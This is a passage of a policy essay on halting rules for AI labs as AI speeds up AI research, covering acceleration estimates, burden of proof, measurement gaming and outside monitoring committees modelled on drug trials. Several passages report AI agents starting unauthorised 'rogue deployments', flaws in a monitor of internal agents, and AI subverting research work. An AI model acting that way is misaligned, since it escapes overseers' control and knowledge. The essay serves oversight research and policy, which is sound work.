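A twelvefold speed-up in half of the work makes the whole only about 1.8 times as fast, so the answer may be consistent with a factor of 2. A person who finishes ten experiments in an afternoon may also have chosen experiments that were not worth running before the speed-up.

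Such an answer is hard even to interpret. Anthropic once reported a fourfold gain in its employees' productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests taking this literally to mean that the company would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. Output counts are similarly hard to interpret, so Anthropic did not treat an eightfold rise in its engineers' code as an eightfold gain in productivity.

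METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic had used the survey to support its claim that models automating research posed very little risk. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing might have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

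Surveys can still help detect a change. If the same people answer the same question every month, a constant tendency to exaggerate cancels out in the comparison. But the tendency may not be constant, particularly if employees know that a high number could halt their work.

### Tests and the lab's real work

All of METR's main figures concern well-specified tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Naam (2026) argues that such figures greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compared forecasts based on test scores with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their employees actually give to AI. The length of task that a model completes successfully 80% of the time was 33 times as long in the forecasts as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

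This gap would not distort an acceleration factor if it stayed constant. If models always handled real tasks one-fortieth as long as their test scores suggested, their progress on real work would speed up by the same factor as their progress on tests. Naam's other finding is more of a problem. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted, so the gap was widening. A factor of 2 on tests might then correspond to a smaller factor on the work that produces new models.

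Four months at one company is a short record, however, and employees' requests are not a fixed test. Employees may give a better model messier tasks, which would make its progress look slower than it was. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how far METR's finding applies to complex work, but considers it significant because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

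### Measuring the chain reaction instead

The acceleration factor shows how fast a lab is moving, but the fear behind a halting threshold is runaway progress. Another approach, recursive criticality, is to test whether each gain in capability leads, through better AI research, to a further gain at least as large. The name comes from nuclear physics, where a reaction is critical when each splitting atom causes, on average, one more to split.

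Call the ratio between the second gain and the first r. Suppose people's own work adds 1 unit of progress in each generation of models, and AI adds r times the gain of the generation before:

gain in this generation = 1 + r × gain in the last generation

If r is below 1, the gains level off at 1/(1 − r). If it is 1 or more, they keep growing.

| Generation | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
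| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4.64 |
| Long run | 2.00 | No limit |

A lab with a ratio of 0.5 settles at twice its old pace, while a lab with a ratio of 1.1 passes that pace in the second generation and keeps accelerating. A single measurement of 2 isn't enough to distinguish these cases, although a halt would be much more urgent in the second. The same formula gives a long-run factor of 5 for a ratio of 0.8, so even OpenAI's threshold could be met by a process whose acceleration levels off. Such a lab would not necessarily be safe, because a steady fivefold pace could also outrun its safeguards.

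Nobody can yet estimate the ratio with useful precision, and the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected give a wide range. Anthropic's engineers reported a productivity gain for each point on the capability index, and dividing it by the gain needed for self-sustaining acceleration gives 0.6. With the faster estimate of algorithmic progress, the ratio is 1.3. If the engineers overstated their productivity and AI had only doubled it, the ratio could be as low as 0.3.

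Better estimates would require information that the acceleration factor does not need. A lab would have to separate AI's contribution from people's in every generation, though METR could only offer a rough judgement for one. The lab would also have to know how long an improvement takes to affect the next model, which dprkay guesses is three to six months for improvements to pre-training. The ratio may also change over time, since it would fall if good ideas became harder to find and rise if agents took over the tasks that now wait for a person.

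If a lab simply waited for more measurements, its gains could grow substantially before it confirmed that they were growing. Suppose it compared two successive gains, each measured with the same relative uncertainty as METR's factor of 1.9, and found the second 20% larger. Even if AI had caused all of both gains, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.8 to 1.9. The lab would need around six independent comparisons of that quality to rule out a ratio of 1, which would mean no growth. If the true ratio was 1.2, its gains would have tripled by then.

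## Where the boundary should lie, and who bears the burden of proof

A lab whose best estimate is 1.9 may not know whether it is below a boundary of 2. The stopping rule must therefore also assign the burden of proof, by requiring either the lab to show that it is below the boundary or someone else to show that it is above.

### Three rules for one estimate

No lab has promised to halt at an acceleration factor of 2, so the threshold in the following example is hypothetical. The example uses METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

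Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, which turn doubling and halving into steps of equal size. The interval runs from ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to ln 2.8 ≈ 1.03. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.62/3.92 ≈ 0.16. With a flat prior, which gives every value equal weight in advance, there is about a 37% chance that the true factor is at least 2. This is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (ln 2 − ln 1.9)/0.16 ≈ 0.32.

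Three reasonable rules give different answers:

| Rule | Result at 1.9 | Lowest estimate that causes a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Halt if the best estimate is at least 2 | No halt | 2.00 |
| Halt unless the lab can exclude 2 (the whole interval is below 2) | Halt | 1.46 |
| Halt only if someone can prove 2 (the whole interval is above 2) | No halt | 2.73 |

The last two rules lead to different decisions for every estimate between about 1.46 and 2.73. If the true factor were exactly 2, this would happen 95% of the time. The burden of proof can therefore matter more than the boundary. A lab that had to rule out a factor of 3.73 to keep going would halt at the same estimate, 2.73, as a lab that halted only on proof that the factor was at least 2.

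Anthropic and METR were in effect using different rules in 2026. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was below 2, which fits the first rule. METR found that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which would cause a halt under the second.

The 37% is only approximate, because METR's interval is lopsided. Its midpoint on the log scale is 2.05, and centring the calculation there gives 56%. The prior matters even more. Someone who had expected a factor of about 1.2, with as much confidence as METR's measurement deserves, would put the chance at 0.6%. A rule based on such a probability must fix the prior in advance, or people can reopen the dispute over the burden of proof by arguing about the prior.

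### How often each rule would be wrong

The same standard error shows how likely each rule is to halt a lab after one measurement:

| True factor | Best estimate | Lab must exclude 2 | Someone must prove 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Under 0.1% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 56% | Under 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 2.5 | 92% | Over 99.9% | 29% |
| 3.0 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 72% |

The lab will often halt at a true factor of 1.5 if it bears the burden of proof, but if its critics bear it, the lab has more than a one in four chance of carrying on at a factor of 3.

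The burden of proof also affects how hard a lab tries to measure its own speed. A lab gains from poor data if someone else has to prove that it has crossed the boundary, because doubling the standard error would raise the estimate needed for a halt from 2.73 to 3.73. If the lab has to show that it hasn't crossed, better data let it keep working. Since the lab controls most of the data, this is a good reason to put the burden on the lab.

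Magic, a company that builds AI for coding, promised to halt model development if its models exceed set benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, so missing evidence would stop the work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the labs' policies, quotes this promise but gives Magic's policy on pausing development a score of only 25%, partly because it does not say how much mitigation would be enough once a danger appeared.

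Putting the whole burden of proof on the lab is open to a serious objection. METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and more scores of the same kind would not narrow that range. A lab that had to rule out 2 under every reasonable analysis would have to halt now and might never be able to resume. People who want an immediate halt may welcome that, but they should argue for it openly instead of relying on a rule that only appears conditional.

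### What each mistake costs

A rule can fall between these extremes if its designers compare the cost of a false alarm, F, with the cost of a late halt, H. If p is the chance that the lab has crossed the boundary, continuing has an expected loss of p × H, and halting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. Halting is better when

p > F / (F + H)

With the standard error from the example, each ratio of costs implies a different estimate at which to halt:

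| Cost of a late halt relative to a false alarm | Halt if the chance of a crossing exceeds | Estimate at which to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 97.5% | 2.73 |
| 1/3 | 75% | 2.23 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.00 |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.80 |
| 10 times | 9% | 1.62 |
| 39 times | 2.5% | 1.46 |

Requiring proof that the boundary has been crossed therefore makes sense only if a false alarm is about 39 times as bad as a late halt, and requiring proof that it hasn't been crossed makes sense only if a late halt is about 39 times as bad as a false alarm. At METR's estimate of 1.9, the lab should halt if a late halt would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

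The possible losses are much harder to estimate. The Institute for Progress says a slowdown could postpone benefits such as new cures and faster economic growth. But it also says waiting is politically risky, because if serious harm came first, the public might demand something cruder, such as a broad ban on data centres.

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a disaster does 1,000. If a late halt raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it adds 10 units of expected harm, and the lab should halt at an estimate of 1.62. If it raises the chance by only 0.05 points, it adds half a unit, and the lab should wait for an estimate of 2.14. Much of the disagreement about boundaries is about this added risk, which an acceleration factor does not measure.

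### How much progress passes before a halt

Detecting a crossing takes time, and so does deciding what to do. If AI progress runs at a factor of g and the two steps take L months, the lab makes g × L months of progress at the old rate before work stops:

| Delay | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a monthly check and a prompt decision) | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
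| 3 months (slower detection and a prompt decision) | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 6 months (slower detection and a three-month review) | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |

The boundary should lie below the speed that the rule is meant to prevent, because development can keep accelerating until a halt takes effect. Suppose that speeding up development by a factor of 3 would be dangerous and that a halt takes six months. The boundary must then be no higher than about 2.1 if the factor doubles every year, or 1.5 if it doubles every six months.

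*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposes a rule with this kind of margin. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers it very dangerous for AI to triple the pace of a lab's software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and tools rather than more chips. He wants labs to pause when the pace doubles unless they have strong protections in place. Software is only one source of AI progress, so a lab would reach his factor of 2 before it reached a factor of 2 in overall capabilities.

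Davidson would measure the pace of progress every two months and call for a pause when a lab had made three years' worth of progress in 18 months. The long window guards against a lucky streak, but it reacts slowly. If the pace suddenly doubled, the lab would take the full 18 months to reach the threshold. If the pace tripled, it would take nine months, in which the lab would make 27 months' worth of progress. Davidson would shorten the window to six months if AI was very likely the cause, and a lab whose pace tripled would then reach the threshold in three months.

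Longer windows make the problem worse. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration for its forecasters as a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. That definition is clear enough for a forecast but would make a poor halting threshold. If the pace suddenly rose to five times normal, the two-year average would take a year to reach three times normal, and that year would contain as much progress as five years at the normal pace.

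### Checking every month

More frequent checks shorten the delay but raise the chance of at least one false alarm. Suppose a lab's true factor stays at 1.6 and the lab halts whenever its best estimate reaches 2. With the standard error from the example, one check has an 8% chance of a false alarm, and twelve independent monthly checks would have a 63% chance of at least one.

A spending function could control the risk of a false alarm by dividing it among the checks. The lab's research has no planned end, but the lab could set a limit on this risk for each year. If it allowed a 10% risk and divided it equally among twelve monthly checks, each check would have a risk of about 0.83%, and the monthly boundary would rise from 2 to about 2.34. At a true factor of 2.5, one check would then detect the crossing 66% of the time instead of 92%, and three checks would detect it 96% of the time. Lowering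 the risk of a false alarm would therefore often delay detection by a month or two.

In practice, monthly estimates share most of their data, so the risk of a false alarm over the year would lie between 8% and 63%. A statistician would have to simulate the overlap to set the right boundary. The overlap also means that each new estimate adds little information, so a crossing missed in March may well be missed again in April.

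Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor of this kind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They simulated years of test scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, fitted a line with one bend, and raised an alarm if the slope after the bend was steep enough. With moderate noise, the monitor detected the doubling within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

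Suppose a real doubling has a 20% chance of happening and the monitor would catch it 90% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm would be right only about 37% of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor to flag cases for further investigation, alongside other evidence. Better data would help more than a different boundary, because noise had by far the largest effect on detection time.

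### One boundary or several

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, looked for a boundary that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted. They proposed a pace of at least five times the earlier trend, sustained for at least three months. Three months at five times the trend produces 15 months of progress, 12 more than normal, and a year at double the trend also produces 12 extra months. They use this equivalence to reconcile OpenAI's factor with Anthropic's.

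Their formula divides a model's gain over an earlier model by the time between them, then divides the result by the old rate:

factor = [(new score − earlier score) / years between the models] / old yearly gain

For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, they compared its score of 161 with the 145 of Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That gain equals 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the old rate of 16.4. This factor is well short of their boundary but past a boundary of 2. Measured from Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos, the factor was 3.29. The title of a forum post about the same release, *Over eight months of progress in two*, implies a factor above 4. With so few models, the choice of starting point can determine whether a lab has crossed the boundary.

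Anterola and colleagues present their boundary as a minimum that every company should be able to accept. It measures gains the lab made before the new model was available to help, and the next gains may come faster. The boundary is therefore suitable for confirming a large speed-up, but it comes too late to be the only protection.

Several boundaries would let a lab take cheap measures early and keep expensive ones for stronger evidence. The next table is another illustration, with boundaries and probabilities chosen to show how the method works:

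| Boundary | Chance of a crossing that triggers action | Action | At an estimate of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | More frequent measurement and wider outside access to the data | Applies (93%) |
| 2 | 25% | Halt to using the newest model for research on more capable ones | Applies (37%) |
| 3 | 10% | Halt to all training of more capable models | Does not apply (0.2%) |

The first threshold triggers a warning and the others trigger a halt. The required probability falls as the boundary rises because a late halt does more harm at higher speeds. A lab also has less reason to dispute each crossing if a small difference in measurement doesn't decide whether all of its research stops. But tiers help only if the middle one requires a halt, because a lab that responded to every crossing with more monitoring would have no stopping rule.

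### Signs that come before the speed-up

An acceleration factor detects a speed-up only after it has begun, so Davidson adds an early-warning test in case the speed-up is sudden. The lab would give a new model, for example, ten AI research tasks. If the model could not do five of them unaided, the lab could argue that a large acceleration was very unlikely. If it could, the lab would pause, then let a few employees use the model in a randomised trial of its effect on their work. This places the burden of proof on the lab, and the test only has to rule out a large speed-up, not measure it accurately.

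*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour, and how often AI systems subvert the work. The Institute for Progress would add how often people review each type of task or intervene in it, and how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. A lab could collect these figures every week without waiting for a new model.

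It is difficult to base a boundary on how much AI speeds up research labour, because labour is only one input to progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would at first take roughly a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour, and perhaps a tenfold one after several months, as the easier ideas run out. Redwood Research estimates that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. On the same curve, doubling the pace would take a speed-up of about 5.6 times. Since a halting threshold could reasonably be set anywhere from 4 to 10 times, labour speed-up is better suited to triggering a warning than a halt.

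Another possible early sign is the ratio of the gain from one round of self-improvement to the gain from the round before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that this ratio can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. In Burtsev's model, growth is limited by how long an improvement takes to feed into a better system. With a ratio of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the extra progress could double no faster than about every 23 months, but a two-month cycle would cut that to under eight months. The boundary should therefore be lower for a lab that produces new models quickly.

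Burtsev also finds that labs can amplify one another's progress. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two labs produces another 0.7 units at that lab and 0.4 at its rival. Each lab's effect on itself is below 1, but adding its effect on its rival brings the total to 1.1. A rule that tested each lab separately would miss this combined effect.

### Gaming a published measurement

A lab that knows which number will stop its work can try to change that number without slowing down. Release dates are easy to manipulate, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a company could delay a release to stay below their boundary. If a boundary of 2 had applied to Mythos, delaying its release by another 45 days would have lowered the factor from 2.66 to just under 2, even if the lab had used the model for internal research during those days. Dating each model from when most employees could use it, as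 METR did, would prevent this.

The baseline can also move. If the pace of progress doubles every year and the lab always compares it with the previous year's pace, the measured speed-up factor stays at 2, even after three years, when progress is eight times as fast as at the start. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a fixed reference period.

A lab could also test its models with weaker tools or less computing than its own researchers use. This would understate the newest models' performance most if they benefit most from better tools and more computing. Or the lab could choose the most favourable analysis. Even if no one means to mislead, the published figure can change quickly. Mowshowitz notes that a speed-up of "at least" 1.5 in an Anthropic system card became about 1.9 in METR's report six weeks later. A rule therefore has to specify which data, analysis and date count.

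Commercial pressure can instead inflate the number. Labs want high scores, and *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its own tests, which would exaggerate its progress. The Institute for Progress reported that Anthropic's index showed a recent acceleration as of August 2026, while Epoch AI's independent tests did not. If a lab could pick between the two indexes after seeing the results, it could decide for itself whether to halt.

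Keeping the boundary secret would make it harder to game, but would also prevent the public from checking whether the lab had kept its promise. It is better to publish the boundary and the method while keeping the test questions private, and to use more than one measurement. Suppose a lab tracks three independent indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real crossing. Halting when at least two signal a crossing would cut false alarms to about 3% and catch about 90% of real crossings. The lab would also have to manipulate two indicators to avoid a halt. Indicators that rely on the same tests would offer much less protection, because one distortion could affect them all.

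## Who should decide that the boundary has been crossed?

A stopping rule can set the boundary and the burden of proof, but someone still has to apply it to uncertain data, and a lab that wants to continue will tend to resolve doubts in its own favour. For more than fifty years, sponsors of large clinical trials have asked outside committees to make such judgements.

### How a data monitoring committee works

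The idea goes back to a 1967 report to the US National Heart Institute, which was beginning to pay for trials that ran in many hospitals at once. The report, by a group led by the statistician Bernard Greenberg, recommended that outside experts review each trial's progress and that the institute have a way to end a trial early, for example if the data were conclusive sooner than expected.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the modern version of the data monitoring committee in guidance from March 2006. The guidance is not binding, and American regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent. But sponsors usually appoint one for a large trial that measures deaths or serious illness.

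The committee works under a charter, which should be in place before the first interim analysis. The charter covers who the members are, how often they meet, what data they receive, which statistical boundaries they use and how they report recommendations. Members usually include doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. The sponsor picks and pays them, but the FDA advises sponsors not to choose their own employees, the trial's investigators or anyone with a significant financial stake in the result.

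Ideally, a statistician with no other role in the trial compares the groups and writes the committee's report. Each meeting begins with an open session, where the sponsor's staff and the investigators discuss matters such as recruitment and missing records without learning how each group is doing. They then leave, and the committee members and the statistician examine each group's results in a closed session. Nobody else should see those results while the trial is running. A sponsor that knew its drug was falling behind could change the trial's plan to rescue it, and doctors who heard that the drug was ahead might refuse to give patients the placebo.

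The committee normally recommends and the sponsor decides, because the sponsor is legally responsible for the trial. The sponsor would still find it difficult to ignore a recommendation to stop for safety, since the FDA expects to hear about it and the committee's members could resign. In February 2024 the FDA published a draft that would replace the 2006 guidance once final. It keeps the same basic structure and adds advice for newer kinds of trial, such as those that change their design partway through.

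Real committees don't always match this description. DAMOCLES, a British research group, found in 2005 that committees differed widely in how they worked, and wrote a model charter to make them more consistent. In 2017 the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership between the FDA and Duke University, published a survey of people involved with these committees. It found that members had little formal training and mostly learned by serving.

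### Two tests of independence

In January 1999 the drug company Merck began VIGOR, a trial of its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. Merck hoped to show that rofecoxib caused fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds.

According to documents that emerged in later lawsuits, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems by November 1, 1999, compared with 41 on naproxen. The groups were nearly equal in size, so Z was about (79 − 41)/√(79 + 41) ≈ 3.5, close to the strict Haybittle–Peto boundary. In December the risk was still about twice as high on rofecoxib. The committee voted to continue the trial and asked Merck to write a plan for analysing the heart problems before the trial ended.

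The committee had some reason to hesitate. Rofecoxib did prevent stomach bleeding, and because VIGOR had no placebo group, the gap in heart trouble between the two drugs could have meant that naproxen protected the heart. But whatever the cause, patients on rofecoxib were having more heart trouble than they would have had on naproxen. A harm boundary written in advance, like the one CAST's committee added before enrolment, would have made that difference harder to set aside.

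The committee was also less independent than it should have been. A Merck statistician presented the data to its members. In early 2000 its chair disclosed that he and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares, and he agreed to consult for Merck at $5,000 a day. The consulting agreement came after the December vote, and nobody has shown that money influenced the decision. But because of these ties outsiders can't be sure, and conflict-of-interest rules exist partly to prevent that doubt. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

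In 2021, by contrast, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health challenged a company's account of its own results. The committee oversaw several companies' Covid-19 vaccine trials, including AstraZeneca's. On March 22, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective, based on 141 cases of illness recorded up to mid-February. The committee had seen later data, and it wrote that day to the company and to government health agencies that AstraZeneca had chosen the result "most favorable for the study" over the most recent and complete one, and that the true figure might be between 69% and 74%. One of the agencies made the concern public within hours. By March 25, AstraZeneca had published a fuller analysis with 190 cases, which put effectiveness at 76%.

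The correction was only three percentage points, and the public quarrel may have damaged trust in the vaccine more than that justified. But the correction took only three days, because the committee had the full data and could write to someone other than the company.

### From a veto to redaction

External evaluators of AI models started with much less power. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies used to require METR to submit certain evaluation reports for their review and approval before publication.

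METR removed the veto in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot studied whether AI agents inside the companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

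However, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. It could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the pilot's design and some of its judgements. It challenged few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

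The right to leave silently is the most serious of these weaknesses. The companies that expect the worst findings have the most reason to leave, so the published assessments could make the industry look safer than it is. If a drug company dismissed its monitoring committee halfway through a trial, regulators would almost certainly ask why.

METR had better terms when it measured Anthropic's speed-up in the autumn. Brinsa reports that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Anthropic could also redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details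 of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was to examine how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and had not yet reached a conclusion. Those figures would matter a great deal under a halt on a whole class of research, because they would show whether the lab had moved the work elsewhere.

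On October 15, about two weeks after signing a White House accord that calls for outside auditors, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

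*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). These redactions can remove some of the evidence that would let others check the evaluators' conclusions.

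| Feature | Committee for a drug trial | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A fee from the sponsor, with no significant stake in the result | No money, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Access to data | All the results for each group | Extensive, but Anthropic could decline requests |
| Who sees the results first | The committee and its statistician | Anthropic |
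| Publication | Results stay confidential during the trial, and investigators normally publish them afterwards | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic can redact the evidence |
| Power | Recommends a halt to the sponsor | Publishes an opinion |

An AI lab can't copy the drug-trial rule that a monitoring committee sees the results before the sponsor does. A sponsor can wait years to learn how its trial is going, but a lab has to watch its models closely to train them and keep them under control. At best, a committee monitoring an AI lab could see the same results as soon as the lab does.

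### Whether METR is independent enough

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it accepts significant free use of the companies' models.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The tokens METR receives from the labs are their main product, and are worth a great deal of money even if METR never sells them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to lab employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes. Banks have no such power over the government supervisors who work inside them, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators.

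METR's conduct has been more independent than this criticism suggests. In May 2026 METR publicly faulted the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it questioned the company's public claim that its speed-up was below a factor of 2. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the relevant period and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. VIGOR's committee had no such safeguard against its chair's ties.

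A company's ability to withdraw access is harder to deal with. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, and an organisation that exists to study unreleased models can do little without that access. A trial committee's charter entitles it to the trial's data even if its last recommendation was unwelcome. METR would have similar protection if Anthropic signed a multi-year access contract that the company could not end because of a critical finding.

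### Who decides inside the labs

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's research threshold is met when the company itself, rather than an outsider, determines that it is. The Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the policy and shares the final decision on each risk report with the chief executive, much like a drug trial manager who interprets the protocol and also reads the results.

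Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust offers some protection. Its members hold no shares in the company, which designed the trust to choose a majority of the board. External reviewers need the trust's approval, and it can demand an outside review of a risk report. But the trust and the board usually receive the report only after the two executives have approved it.

Anthropic is required to commission an outside review only after the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold. A lab that wrongly decided its model was below the threshold would therefore avoid the review most likely to reveal the mistake. Anthropic went beyond this minimum in the autumn, when it gave METR access before declaring that a model had crossed the threshold.

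Once a compulsory review begins, its rules are good. Reviewers receive a report with almost no redactions and must say publicly whether the redactions in the published version are reasonable. They can criticise Anthropic's conduct as long as they don't reveal its secrets. Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a family member, romantic partner or housemate there. It also excludes organisations whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. METR has other funders, but much of its reputation depends on its access to labs, so a strict reading of this condition might count against it.

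OpenAI's board has a committee that oversees the leadership's safety decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release. But that power does not cover research that AI agents do inside the company.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5's biological and hacking abilities, but not its capacity for self-improvement. SecureBio and a US government centre ran the biological tests, and the security company Irregular and two government bodies ran the hacking tests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research have since spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working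 system, but METR has not verified the repairs. The exercise tested whether OpenAI could catch a misbehaving agent, not how much agents were speeding up its research.

### A charter for an AI monitoring committee

A lab could adapt the trial committee's charter to its own stopping rule. The numbers below are illustrative, and the lab should set its own before any measurement comes close to the boundary.

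| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the lab has crossed the published boundary, using the data, baseline and analysis that the stopping rule specifies |
| Members | Seven people, including statisticians, AI researchers and a security specialist. The lab nominates them and an outside body approves them. They serve three-year terms, and the lab can't dismiss them |
| Conflicts of interest | No shares, paid work, job negotiations or close personal relationships at any frontier lab. Members publish their interests every year |
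| Funding | The lab pays three years' costs in advance into a fund that it doesn't control |
| Data | The committee's own analysts work at the lab and take the figures directly from its systems, including those for unreleased models and the use of computing power |
| Missing data | If the lab withholds something the rule requires, the committee treats the boundary as crossed until the lab supplies it |
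| Meetings | Monthly, with an open session for the lab's staff and a closed one for members and analysts. Any member can call an extra meeting within 72 hours |
| Decision | A majority vote within seven days of the meeting, with dissents recorded |
| Effect | The halt in the stopping rule begins unless the lab's board overrules the committee in writing and publishes its reasons |
| Publication | The committee publishes its finding and the vote within seven days. The lab can redact evidence, but not the finding or the committee's account of how much the redactions matter |
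| Second recipient | A government agency receives the full report at the same time as the lab |

The clause on missing data puts the burden of proof on the lab, which controls the evidence. If the stopping rule had required figures on computing power, the clause would have given Anthropic a strong reason not to drop that check. The idea of a second recipient comes from the AstraZeneca case, where the committee could write to people who did not depend on the company.

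The clause on effect goes further than most trial charters because an AI committee, unlike a trial committee, would have no regulator backing its recommendation. The board could still refuse to halt, but it would have to take responsibility publicly.

### Secrecy, scarce experts and speed

Labs have a serious reason to keep some evidence secret. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the information had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research. If he is right, publishing it would speed up the race that a halt is meant to slow. That justifies withholding details from the public, but not from a committee that has promised confidentiality. Anthropic already shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so the committee's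 seven members and three analysts would add at most 5% to the number of people who know.

A closed committee would not satisfy everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science can't yet support the auditing people talk about. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She believes that safety standards can't develop while people have to rely on judgements they can't examine. Her objection applies most strongly to a committee that rules on safety in general. Deciding whether one specified measurement has crossed one boundary takes less scientific agreement, though somebody must still choose how to analyse it. The charter could require the lab to release the redacted evidence after a year,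 when it would be less useful to rivals, so that other researchers could check the committee's work.

There may be enough experts for this task, even though they are scarce. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. At that rate, five labs would need 12 or 13 analysts, and METR alone has about 35 employees, according to Gyges. He is more persuasive when he doubts that such a small organisation could check everything Anthropic does.

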